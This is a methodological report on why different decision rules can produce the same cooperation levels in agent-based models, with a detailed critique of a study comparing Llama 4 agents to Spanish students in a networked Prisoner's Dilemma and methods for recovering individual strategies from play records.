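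The reply from the model's creators to the criticism about refusal accepts that agents with identical tags always help in their model, but says that cooperation can survive the option to refuse if mutation doesn't create refusers too often. This is a fair point, because in the version that produced 1.48%, each offspring of an agent with zero tolerance has a one-in-twenty chance of refusing everybody, since 10% of offspring get a changed tolerance and half of those changes are downwards. The reply also reports that cooperation still emerged when never helping was a separate inherited trait, to an extent that depended on many other settings. Tags may therefore support cooperation under some conditions, but the 73.6% came from a program in which copies could not refuse each other.

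### How ethnocentric agents win

Five years later, Hammond and Axelrod published a tag model in which agents can refuse to help their own kind. They were interested in ethnocentrism, which here means cooperating with members of one's own group but not with others. Each agent has one of four tags and two inherited choices, whether to cooperate with agents that share its tag and whether to cooperate with agents that don't. That makes four strategies:

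- **ethnocentric**: cooperate only with the same tag
- **humanitarian**: cooperate with everyone
- **selfish**: cooperate with nobody
- **traitorous**: cooperate only with other tags

Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose opposite edges connect. Each round, one random immigrant arrives, and every agent's chance of reproducing starts at 12%. Each agent then plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with up to four neighbours. Cooperating lowers an agent's own chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raises its neighbour's by 3. Offspring go into an empty neighbouring cell, and each agent then has a 10% chance of dying. After 2,000 rounds, about 75% of agents are ethnocentric, 15% humanitarian, 8% selfish and 2% traitorous.

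Hammond and Axelrod argued that ethnocentric agents are better at resisting free riders. When a cluster of ethnocentric agents borders a selfish cluster with another tag, it gives the selfish agents nothing, whereas humanitarians would help them. A rival explanation is that ethnocentric agents exploit humanitarians, accepting their help across the border between clusters and giving none back. Under both explanations, ethnocentric agents should pull ahead as the grid fills up and clusters meet, and they do so at around round 300.

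The two can be told apart by banning some of the strategies. The table shows the average number of agents with each strategy over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, in ten simulated worlds.

| Strategies allowed | Ethnocentric | Humanitarian | Selfish | Traitorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 |
| All but ethnocentric | – | 1,368 | 115 | 150 |
| All but humanitarian | 1,395 | – | 139 | 32 |
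| Ethnocentric and humanitarian | 1,369 | 257 | – | – |

Without ethnocentric competitors, humanitarians suppress selfish agents about as well as ethnocentric agents do. In the last row, where there are no free riders, ethnocentric agents still make up 84% of the agents using the two leading strategies, the same share as when all four strategies are present. So direct exploitation explains why humanitarians lose, and the original explanation was wrong.

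A statistical analysis of 50 further worlds supports the same conclusion. Humanitarian numbers fell as ethnocentric numbers rose, and the number of selfish agents mediated essentially none of that relationship. This is weaker evidence than the bans, because it relates population counts averaged over all 50 worlds and doesn't track individual agents displacing one another. The averaging also hides differences in how the worlds began. Humanitarians led early on in 16 worlds, ethnocentric agents led from the start in another 16, and neither had a clear early lead in the remaining 18, though all 50 ended up ethnocentric.

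The tags have little to do with why agents in this model cooperate, and affect only who gets left out. On a grid without tags, about 80% of agents are cooperators. When agents have tags but interact with four randomly chosen partners per round, 86% are selfish. Cooperation therefore depends on the grid, where offspring live next to their parents and most neighbours are related through a common immigrant ancestor.

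Ethnocentric agents may therefore succeed because they are, in effect, helping relatives. On the grid, "help neighbours with my tag" and "help my relatives" lead to almost the same choices, since a neighbour with the same tag is a relative 89% of the time and a relative has the same tag 95% of the time. Weakening this link shows that kinship matters more than the tag. When offspring change their tag about 30% of the time, humanitarians overtake ethnocentric agents. If some agents can recognise relatives directly, those agents come to make up 76% of the population, and ethnocentric agents make up 16%.

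None of this refutes the claim in Hammond and Axelrod's abstract that ethnocentric behaviour can emerge from local competition between individuals. But the model is poor evidence about why people favour strangers from their own group, because its ethnocentric agents mostly help agents that are not strangers.

### Copying successful neighbours

The third case starts with the rule of copying whichever neighbour earned the most, which theorists assumed people follow and then tested on them. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperation can persist on a grid of agents who use this rule. Santos and Pacheco argued in 2005 that cooperation does even better on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many connections. A hub surrounded by cooperators earns a lot because it plays so many games, and its neighbours copy it. A hub that cooperates therefore keeps earning, while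 the income of one that defects collapses as its neighbours start to defect too.

The payoffs from a later experiment in Madrid show how copying works on a grid. Each player has eight neighbours and makes one choice that applies to all of them. For each neighbour, a player earns 7 cents if both cooperate, 10 cents if only the neighbour cooperates, and nothing if the neighbour defects. If everyone faced the same mix of cooperators and defectors, defecting would earn more. But suppose a straight border separates an area of cooperators from an area of defectors.

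- A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 35 cents.
- A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 30 cents.
- A cooperator further inside has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 56 cents.

A defector on the border switches to cooperation because its highest-earning neighbour is a cooperator, while cooperators on the border keep cooperating because their highest-earning neighbour is a cooperator further inside the cooperators' area. The border therefore moves one row into the defectors' area each round. A lone defector among cooperators earns 80 cents and converts its eight neighbours, but the block of nine then stops growing, because every cooperator beside it has a cooperating neighbour that earns 56 cents and no defector earns more than 50.

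All of this requires agents to copy successful agents. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used human players to test the effect of a grid, because the models' predictions depended so heavily on details such as the copying rule. According to *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, 169 engineering students played in April 2009 with the payoffs above.

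*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people in 25 groups. In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours on a square grid, and in the other ten, their neighbours changed after every interaction. The experiments produced far less cooperation than the models predict, and the way people updated their choices did not promote it. Fixed neighbours would be expected to help cooperation if people copied successful players, because clusters of cooperators can't form when neighbours keep changing.

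The test of hubs was much larger, with 1,229 final-year students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*. Many cooperated at first and then drifted towards defection, and the researchers concluded that networks with hubs do not promote cooperation among people. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* (2018) objects that a single game of fewer than 71 rounds is too short to show where such a population will end up. Cooperation might have settled at another level in a longer game, but that would support the prediction only if people also began to copy their best-paid neighbours.

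People seem to respond to how many of their neighbours cooperated. Some always cooperate and some always defect, but many are "moody" conditional cooperators, who respond to their neighbours mainly if they themselves cooperated in the previous round. Other researchers explain the same pattern as a form of learning. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) calculates how much cooperation the behaviour observed in experiments would produce on very different networks and in a population with no network, and finds the same level in every case.

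A simplified rule shows why. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability

*a* + *b* × (share of its neighbours that cooperated last round)

where *b* is between 0 and 1 and *a* + *b* is at most 1. If every agent cooperates with probability *p*, each expects a share *p* of its neighbours to cooperate, however many neighbours it has. The level stays constant when *p* = *a* + *bp*, which gives *p* = *a*/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, a third of agents cooperate in the long run, whether they live on a grid, on a network with hubs or among random partners. The network matters to agents that copy success because it determines who earns the most, and these agents never look at earnings.

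The experiments are better evidence against the predicted benefit of networks than against imitation itself, since people may imitate a little, or only in certain situations. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, pointed out that almost nobody had checked whether people copy more successful opponents in these games, even though simulations of networks often assume they do.

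### Why knowing the code isn't enough

Someone who builds simulations might object that equifinality is a problem only for those who study people or language models from outside, because in a coded simulation anyone can read the rules the programmer wrote instead of inferring them.

You can tell from the code which rule the agents follow, but not which part of the rule, or of the program around it, produces the outcome. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reported both the "less than or equal to" and the floor at zero, but still attributed cooperation to similarity when it depended on compulsory help between identical agents. Likewise, people who disagreed about why humanitarians lose in the ethnocentrism model had all of its code, but had to run new simulations to find out.

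*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of problem. An error is a mismatch between what the modeller thinks the program does and what it actually does. An artefact occurs when the program does what the modeller intended, but the result comes from an assumption the modeller considered incidental. Reading the code can reveal an error, but finding an artefact requires changing the incidental assumptions and checking whether the result still holds.

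Such changes can reverse a result. *Appearances can be deceiving* describes an attempt to reproduce Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms evolve. Running the model for longer, slightly modifying some parameters, or changing some arbitrary assumptions was enough to produce the opposite result.

Many details of simulations with LLM agents could matter in the same way, such as the order in which a prompt lists the possible moves or how the program handles a reply it can't interpret. If the program records every unclear reply as "cooperate", a model that often gives unclear replies will look cooperative.

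### Searching for many rules at once

In the cases so far, people came across alternative explanations one at a time, often years after the original paper. Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, proposes to search for them systematically. The inverse method starts from a social pattern instead of from hand-designed agents, and has a computer evolve agents that generate it. The modeller specifies six things:

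1. the target, such as a series of observed cooperation rates
2. the building blocks of rules, such as "my last move" or "my neighbours' average"
3. the permitted ways of combining them, such as addition or "if … then"
4. a measure of how close a simulated outcome comes to the target
5. an algorithm that keeps the better rules and varies them, by changing parts at random or often by recombining two rules
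6. a condition for stopping

In one application to cooperation, Miranda and colleagues evolved agent rules that reproduce how people performed in an irrigation experiment, where participants share a water supply.

Such a search yields, at best, a family of rules that all fit well. Epstein regards this as an advantage, because the search can turn up explanations a modeller might not have thought of. Choosing between the rules still takes evidence about individuals, and he suggests judging them by how plausibly they describe human thinking. That criterion won't help with AI agents studied for their own sake.

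The rule that fits best doesn't deserve special trust either. In a model of alcohol consumption in New York State, the best-fitting of the top eight rules was also the most complicated, with square roots nested three deep, while the simplest had the worst fit. People are very unlikely to decide how much to drink by calculating nested square roots, and some of the rule's complexity may only reflect chance patterns in the data.

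Epstein notes that nobody has a useful way to measure how far apart two rules are. Modellers often want to know whether a result still holds after a small change in the rules, but a change that looks small can have an enormous effect. In the tag model, removing "or equal to" from a single comparison eliminated cooperation.

When several rules remain consistent with the observed cooperation, researchers can use them to decide what to test next. If the rules all make the same prediction about a new situation, that prediction doesn't depend on which rule is right, although all of them could be wrong. The most informative experiments are in situations where the predictions differ. In the tag model, the three ways of settling ties agreed at three chances to help but gave 42.6%, 4.4% and 49.6% at two, so researchers would learn more by running the original program at two chances than by running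 it more times at three.

A building block that appears in every surviving rule may be essential, or the rules may share it because they descend from the same early ancestor in the search. Running several independent searches, some of them without that building block, would help distinguish these explanations. The number of surviving rules that contain the building block is not the probability that real agents use it, because that number depends on how the search ran and when it stopped.

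The search is also limited to rules that its building blocks allow. In the applications Epstein presents, all agents in a simulation follow the same rule, which excludes populations with a mix of rules. Yet in an earlier model of when Americans retire, he and Axtell got the best fit from a mixture in which 85% of agents imitated the people around them, 10% calculated the best date and 5% chose at random. The network experiments also found a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. A search for a single shared rule could match the cooperation rate in those experiments with a rule that none of the players followed.

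## Comparing simulated agents with human players at three levels

A language model could also match people's cooperation rate while following a rule that none of them used. Two of the researchers behind the Spanish high-school experiment have since tested for this by putting LLM agents in the students' places. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares agents and students at three levels: the population's cooperation rate over time, how much individuals' cooperation rates differ, and how an individual's move depends on the previous round.

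### The same game with language models

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the original experiment, in which 625 students played on a square lattice with four neighbours each and another 604 played on a heterogeneous network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. As in Madrid, each student made one choice for all neighbours and, for each neighbour, earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

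The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours. They then played 59 control rounds, in which the program gave everyone new neighbours each round but kept the number of neighbours the same. This removed the effect of a stable network.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues reused the networks, the recorded sequence of rewired connections and the number of rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its own earnings and called the two moves green and brown, so that the model would be less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. From the second round on, the prompt listed what the agent and each of its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. The researchers also told each agent that its neighbours were human, which they report substantially affected behaviour.

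They first ran nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the lattice. Cooperation rates varied widely between models, and Qwen3-32B cooperated the most. Rates differed even between versions of the same Llama model whose alignment training had been altered. The researchers chose Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its cooperation rate was closest to the students'.

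If a model fails ten times to give a usable reply, the program records its move as green (cooperation), which could have affected this contest. Llama 4 never failed this way, but the paper doesn't report how often the other eight models did.

### The cooperation rate over time

The students' cooperation rate began at around 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then declined slowly towards 30%. The Llama 4 agents' rate also fell early and then levelled off. Each group's rate was similar on the two networks, but agents that ignored the network would also have produced that similarity.

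Two measures summarise the gap between the human and simulated curves. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap per round. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. The researchers also calculated how strongly the two curves correlate in their levels and in their changes between rounds.

| Network | Human average | Simulated average | MAE | RMSE | Correlation of levels | Correlation of changes |
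|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 0.083 | 0.098 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Lattice, rewired | 29.2% | 23.8% | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Heterogeneous | 40.5% | 31.4% | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Heterogeneous, rewired | 32.2% | 36.1% | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

On the lattice, the simulated average is 7.7 percentage points too low and the average gap between the simulated and human curves is 8.3 points. These numbers are close, so the simulated curve must lie below the human one almost all the time. The same is true on the heterogeneous network with fixed neighbours. A steady shortfall doesn't affect correlation, and any curve that drops early and then flattens out would correlate fairly well with the students'.

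The paper also reports that the average change per round differs by at most 0.004 between humans and simulations, and treats this as a sign of little bias in the level of cooperation. But the difference on the lattice, 0.002 per round, adds up to about 10 percentage points over 50 rounds.

The low correlation between round-to-round changes is less serious than it looks, because some of those changes are due to chance and a second group of students wouldn't reproduce them either. Comparing the students on the lattice with those on the heterogeneous network would roughly show how high this correlation could reasonably be.

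Llama 4's curve has roughly the right shape but is somewhat off in level. With 20 runs averaged, the error on the lattice is 0.099, almost the same as with a single run.

### How much individuals differ

For each player, the researchers calculated the share of rounds they cooperated in. The students' shares ranged from nearly zero to almost one. On the lattice, their standard deviation was 0.170, compared with 0.069 for the Llama 4 agents. Qwen3-32B also produced a narrower distribution than the students did.

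To compare whole distributions, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance. It ranks the players in each population from least to most cooperative, pairs them by rank and averages the gaps:

*W* = (1/*N*) × sum of |human share at rank *k* − simulated share at rank *k*|

Suppose three people cooperate in 10%, 40% and 70% of rounds, and three agents in 35%, 40% and 45%. Both groups average 40%, but the gaps between each person and the corresponding agent are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so the distance, which is the average gap, is about 0.17.

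As a baseline for the distance, the researchers used a null model in which every player cooperates with the same probability in each round. That probability is the students' average cooperation rate. The table gives each population's distance from the students.

| Network | All Llama 4 | 80% Llama 4, 20% random players | Identical coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Lattice, rewired | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
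| Heterogeneous | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.074 |
| Heterogeneous, rewired | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.126 |

On the lattice, the coins' distance from the students is 0.085, about the same as the 0.081 of the best simulation in the table. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that independent behaviour around the population's average can largely explain the variety among students there. If so, the students barely differed in how they tended to behave, and the narrow spread of the LLM agents would hardly matter.

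That conclusion doesn't follow, because two populations can be equally far from the students when both are too uniform. If the students had all chosen at random with the same probability, the distance between 625 of them and another population choosing the same way would have been about 0.005, not 0.085.

The number of rounds provides a more direct check. If everyone cooperates with probability *p* in each of *T* rounds, independently, the standard deviation of their shares is

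√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*)

With *p* = 0.368 and *T* = 51, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.368 × 0.632/51) = 0.068. The students' standard deviation was two and a half times as large, so chance accounts for only about 16% (1/2.5²) of the variance among them.

| Network | Students' standard deviation | Expected from identical coins | Llama 4's standard deviation | Expected from identical coins |
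|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.170 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Lattice, rewired | 0.209 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Heterogeneous | 0.158 | 0.069 | 0.148 | 0.065 |
| Heterogeneous, rewired | 0.209 | 0.061 | 0.089 | 0.063 |

Real players don't choose independently in each round. On the lattice, the students repeated their previous move 64% of the time, against 53% for the coins, and repetition widens the spread because a run of cooperation or defection lasts longer. But if all students had been equally likely to repeat themselves, their standard deviation would still have been only half of what it was. Having helpful or unhelpful neighbours can't explain the rest either, since the students' spread was even larger when their neighbours changed every round, so the students must have differed in how they played.

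The agents in the simulated lattice vary little more than identical coins would, with a standard deviation of 0.069 compared with the 0.064 expected from chance alone. This is unsurprising given the design. All the agents run on the same model and receive the same instructions, and their prompts cover only the previous round, whereas a student could remember a neighbour's defection from twenty rounds earlier. The researchers tried telling agents that they were students, giving them a gender, and varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, but none of these changes made much difference. They didn't try longer memories or detailed, contrasting personalities, so the uniformity may have more to do with this set-up than with language models in general.

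### When the distance hides a good match

In the heterogeneous network, by contrast, the identical coins are closer to the students than the LLM agents are, with a distance of 0.074 compared with 0.091, even though the agents' standard deviation of 0.148 is close to the students' 0.158. The researchers take this to mean that the simulation reproduces human variety less well than the null model does.

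But the Wasserstein distance also includes any difference in averages. The simulated average on this network is 0.091 below the human one, which equals the distance itself. This is only possible if the agent at each rank cooperates no more than the student at that rank. The simulated distribution has nearly the right width but is centered too low. The comparison unfairly favors the coins, because the researchers set the coins' average to match the students'. Subtracting each population's average before calculating the distance would remove this advantage and compare only variety.

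The agents probably vary for a different reason than the students do. Since the agents are copies of one model, the extra spread has to come from their positions in the network. When the program rewires the connections, each agent keeps its number of neighbours but meets new ones every round, and the standard deviation falls from 0.148 to 0.089. Among the students it rose from 0.158 to 0.209. Rewiring seems to remove much of what made the agents different, but the students' differences remained when their neighbours changed.

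The comparison under rewiring isn't quite fair to the model, though. The students had already played 51 rounds when the control began, and some may have learned to defect, whereas the agents had no such experience.

### How players respond to the previous round

The last comparison concerns the decision rule itself. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues estimated the probability that a player cooperates, given the share *m* of its neighbours that cooperated in the previous round and its own previous move. For the students on the lattice, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had fitted two straight lines:

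- after cooperating: 0.457 + 0.122*m*
- after defecting: 0.350 − 0.149*m*

A student who had just cooperated had a 46% chance of cooperating again if no neighbour had cooperated and a 58% chance if all four had. For a student who had just defected, the chance of cooperating next fell from 35% to 20% as more neighbours cooperated, perhaps because cooperative neighbours are more profitable to exploit.

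After defecting, the Llama 4 agents on the lattice were more likely to cooperate if more neighbours had cooperated, the reverse of the students' response. After cooperating, their probability of cooperating again differed from the students' by an RMSE of 0.397, which is large for a probability and about four times the 0.098 error for the cooperation rate. The error after defecting was 0.237. On the heterogeneous network, the errors were 0.355 after cooperating and 0.177 after defecting.

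How often the agents switched moves gives a more intuitive picture. The Llama 4 agents on the lattice changed their move in 42% of rounds. About half of those changes, or 21% of rounds, must have been from cooperation to defection, since the other half went the opposite way. The agents cooperated in only 29% of rounds, so they gave up cooperating roughly 72% of the time and continued 28% of the time. The same calculation for each case gives:

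| Lattice, fixed neighbours | Cooperates after cooperating | Cooperates after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Students | about 51% | about 28% |
| Llama 4 agents | about 28% | about 30% |

The students were "moody", meaning their last move strongly predicted their next one. Averaged over all neighbourhoods, the agents' last move made almost no difference to their next. The 23-point gap between students and agents after cooperation is smaller than the error of 0.397 because that error was measured between players whose neighbours behaved alike. The agents often responded more strongly to their neighbours' behaviour than the students did, so they may have cooperated too little among defectors and too much among cooperators, and these errors would partly cancel in the average.

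This simulation would therefore wrongly predict the effect of placing a few steady cooperators among students, even with 8 points added to correct its cooperation rate. The students would hardly react to their new neighbours. The simulated agents would react more strongly, and after defecting they would tend to react in the wrong direction.

### What random players repair

Comments from the original experiment suggested that some students had played without a stable strategy. The researchers therefore replaced 20% of the LLM agents with players that choose at random, cooperating half the time. They picked 20% because, of the percentages they tried on the lattice, it gave the highest correlation between round-to-round changes.

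With 20% random players, that correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.47, and the share of repeated moves rises from 58% to 63%, close to the students' 64%. The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.101 to 0.081. But the cooperation rate fits slightly worse, with an RMSE of 0.109, and the response after defecting still slopes in the wrong direction. Under rewiring, the curves correlate less well, and the distance on the heterogeneous network increases slightly.

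Adding random players to the simulation also fails to reproduce the human distribution. Random players cooperate in about half of all rounds, while the LLM agents cluster around 29%, so mixing them creates two clusters. The mixture widens the distribution but adds no agents that behave like the students who almost always defected or almost always cooperated.

Most of the fall in the error after cooperation, from 0.397 to 0.255, comes from averaging over different players rather than from a better decision rule. Random players cooperate more often than LLM agents, so although they are 20% of the population, they supply about 30% of the moves that follow cooperation. If the LLM agents kept the same rule and the random players had no error, the overall error would drop to around 0.28.

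Results for larger shares of random players on the lattice show how misleading this measure can be.

| Random players | Error in cooperation rate (RMSE) | Wasserstein distance | Error after cooperating | Error after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.397 | 0.237 |
| 20% | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.255 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.137 |
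| 90% | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.035 | 0.181 |

The error after cooperating is smallest when nine out of ten simulated players ignore the game and choose at random, cooperating half the time. Students who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, whatever their neighbours did, so a constant 50% rate is always within 0.08 of theirs. The error after defecting stays high because random players can't reproduce the difference between how students behaved after cooperating and after defecting. A researcher who reported only the error after cooperating could therefore mistake a mostly random population for a good model of human cooperation.

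Nearly every measure in the table is better with 50% or 60% random players than with 20%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues rightly don't present the mixture as a corrected model of people. If replacing more than half of the language model's decisions with random ones improves the fit, the language model isn't contributing much to it.

### How far the result reaches

The researchers picked Llama 4 because its cooperation rate on the lattice was closest to the students', so the selection partly explains the match. The heterogeneous network and the control rounds are better tests, and the simulated averages there were off by 4 to 9 points. The selection also limits what the study shows about individuals, because a model that matched the students' cooperation rate less closely might have had a more human decision rule. The researchers examined individual behaviour only for Llama 4 and, more briefly,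 for Qwen3-32B.

All nine are older open-weight models that played under one basic prompt in one experiment. Most conditions were run only once, although the 20 repeated runs on each fixed network gave consistent decision rules. The human data are also flawed, because the computer moved for students who took longer than 20 seconds. It made about 10% of the moves and repeated the student's previous move nine times out of ten. This exaggerates how often students repeated themselves, but without those moves they would have done so about 61% of the time, well above the 53% expected from coin flips.

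Newer models won't necessarily behave more like people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares commercial models and finds that cooperation differs across both providers and model generations. A result for Llama 4, whether or not it matches human behavior, is therefore weak evidence about any other model.

### Other comparisons with people

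In a public goods game, agents matched people more closely in aggregate, which makes the difference in their behaviour even clearer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could punish or reward each other. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, against 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment, and like the people, nearly all of them moved to the group with sanctions. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while the models tested ranged from 0 to 0.88. Removing the option to reward might therefore undo cooperation among the agents and leave the human groups largely intact, although nobody has tested this.

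In another network experiment, LLM agents differed from people in the aggregate outcome too. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* reports that people keep cooperating at high levels on fixed networks if the benefits of cooperation are larger than the number of neighbours. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* places LLM agents on similar ring-shaped networks and finds no such effect. The students in Aragon cooperated equally little on both networks, so that experiment couldn't show whether LLM agents respond to a network in the cases where people do.

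*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open-weight models with human data from a two-player game of 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi's rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones, the opposite of the human pattern. Yet averaged over the two conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people 42%, so Phi would look the most human of the five if the data were pooled. The study is small, with one game per model and condition and no significance tests. In the condition with changing partners, the models also played against an agent without memory, while the human participants did not.

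*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) covers a wider range of games. It lists fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare LLM agents with people in strategic games, and every study reports at least one measurable difference. A large enough study will find some difference between almost any two populations, so the direction of the differences is more informative. Models were fairer than people when dividing money, more cooperative on average in public goods games and repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and more sophisticated in a guessing game that rewards thinking about what others will guess. No single adjustment, such as making the agents a little more selfish, would make them play like people in all of these games.

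## Recovering each agent's decision rule

In the Spanish experiment, students cooperated again 58% of the time after they and all four of their neighbours had cooperated. That figure is an average, and perhaps no individual student had a 58% chance of cooperating. Similarly, if half the agents in a simulation always cooperate and half never do, the average cooperation rate is 50%, the same as if every agent decided by flipping a coin.

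Splitting the average by each agent's previous move can make it more misleading. In this population, cooperation follows cooperation 100% of the time and follows defection 0% of the time. A researcher who pools all the moves might conclude that agents respond very strongly to their own last move, although none of them responds to anything. More generally, if agents choose independently in each round but differ in their probability *p* of cooperating, pooling produces a gap of

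P(C after C) − P(C after D) = variance of *p* / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))

where *p̄* is the average of *p*. On the Spanish lattice, the pooled gap was 23 percentage points, and differences between students could account for up to about 11 of them. The typical student was probably less moody than the pooled figures suggest.

Psychologists met the same problem in learning experiments. William Estes showed in 1956 that an average learning curve can have a shape that no individual learner's curve has. If each learner goes from complete failure to complete success in a single trial, but at different times, the average rises gradually. Estes didn't want researchers to discard group curves, because they can still use them to test a hypothesis about individuals. They work out what average the hypothesis implies and reject it if the observed average is different. But they can't infer an individual's rule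 from the average.

In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr recorded a separate rule for each of 44 people in a public goods game. Each participant filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. About half gave more when the others gave more, about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did, and 14% raised their contribution up to a point and then lowered it.

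The mix of decision rules in a population affects whether cooperation lasts. Suppose half of the agents exactly match what others gave in the last round and half give nothing. The average agent then gives half of what others gave. Four agents who followed this average rule and started at 10 tokens would drop to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, but four matchers would stay at 10. A designer could therefore sustain cooperation in some groups by putting matchers together, although the average rule would wrongly imply that this is impossible.

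### Counting what follows each outcome

The simplest way to recover one agent's rule is to count its moves. In a two-player game, the previous round had one of four outcomes, CC, CD, DC or DD, with the agent's own move written first. From the trace, the researcher calculates how often the agent cooperated after each. The result is four probabilities, plus one for the opening move. Game theorists call this a memory-one strategy because it depends on only one past round. Several well-known strategies take this form:

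| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, after which it always defects. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected.

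Agent 1's moves in the invented run at the start of this report fit tit-for-tat, but the estimates for CD and DC each rest on a single move, and DD never occurred.

The decision rules of cooperative agents are especially hard to recover this way. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds and only 2% of them end in CD. The estimate for CD then uses only 20 moves, and if the true probability is near 50%, its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/20) = 0.11. A 95% confidence interval would span more than 40 percentage points. The same 1,000 rounds would give the agent's overall cooperation rate to within about 3 points.

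Counting also fails when the agent remembers more than one round. Suppose an agent defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, and the partner always defects in pairs. The agent cooperates after the first defection and defects after the second, so its estimated chance of cooperating after CD is 50%, though it never chooses at random. Splitting the counts by the last two rounds would reveal the pattern, but it requires sixteen estimates instead of four, and most records are too short for that.

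### Fitting a mixture of named strategies

With short records, it can be more practical to ask which of a few known strategies best accounts for the moves. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the usual method, strategy frequency estimation, in 2011 to study people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but makes the wrong move with probability *γ*. If player *i*'s moves agree with strategy *k* in *m* rounds out of *T*, the probability of that player's record under strategy *k* is

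*P*i(*k*) = (1 − *γ*)^*m* × *γ*^(*T* − *m*)

Nobody knows which strategy player *i* follows, so the researcher weights each strategy by its unknown share of the population, *π*k. A computer then searches for the shares and the value of *γ* that maximise

sum over players of ln [ sum over strategies of *π*k *P*i(*k*) ]

with the shares adding up to 1. The output is an estimated share for each strategy. From these shares, the researcher can also calculate how likely it is that a particular player follows each strategy.

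Agent 1 played C, C, D, C, C against a partner who played C, D, C, C, C. With *γ* set at 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Strategy | Moves it prescribes | Agreements | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 5 | 0.590 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C D D C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 3 | 0.007 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.0001 |

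If all five strategies are equally common, the chance that agent 1 plays tit-for-tat is 0.590 divided by the sum of the last column, or 81%. But if both players had cooperated in all five rounds, the observed moves would have a probability of 0.590 under each of the first four strategies. The data could then establish only the combined share of those four, not the share of each.

Another weakness is that the list of candidates may not include an agent's true rule. The method then assigns the agent to the closest candidate and treats the remaining discrepancies as mistakes. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a study by Kasberger and colleagues of algorithms that learn by trial and error. These algorithms often sustained cooperation through a cycling strategy, win-shift-lose-shift, that people hardly ever use, so a list drawn from experiments with people would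 probably have omitted it. A high estimate of *γ* can be a sign that a rule is missing, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the list is complete if the players nearly always cooperated.

Reading traces by eye introduces its own bias. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports experiments in which people built models to fit histories of play. When several strategies fitted equally well, people tended to infer one that punishes defection. Someone reading transcripts of a cooperative simulation may likewise infer a threat of retaliation that the moves don't demonstrate.

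### Estimates for GPT-5.2

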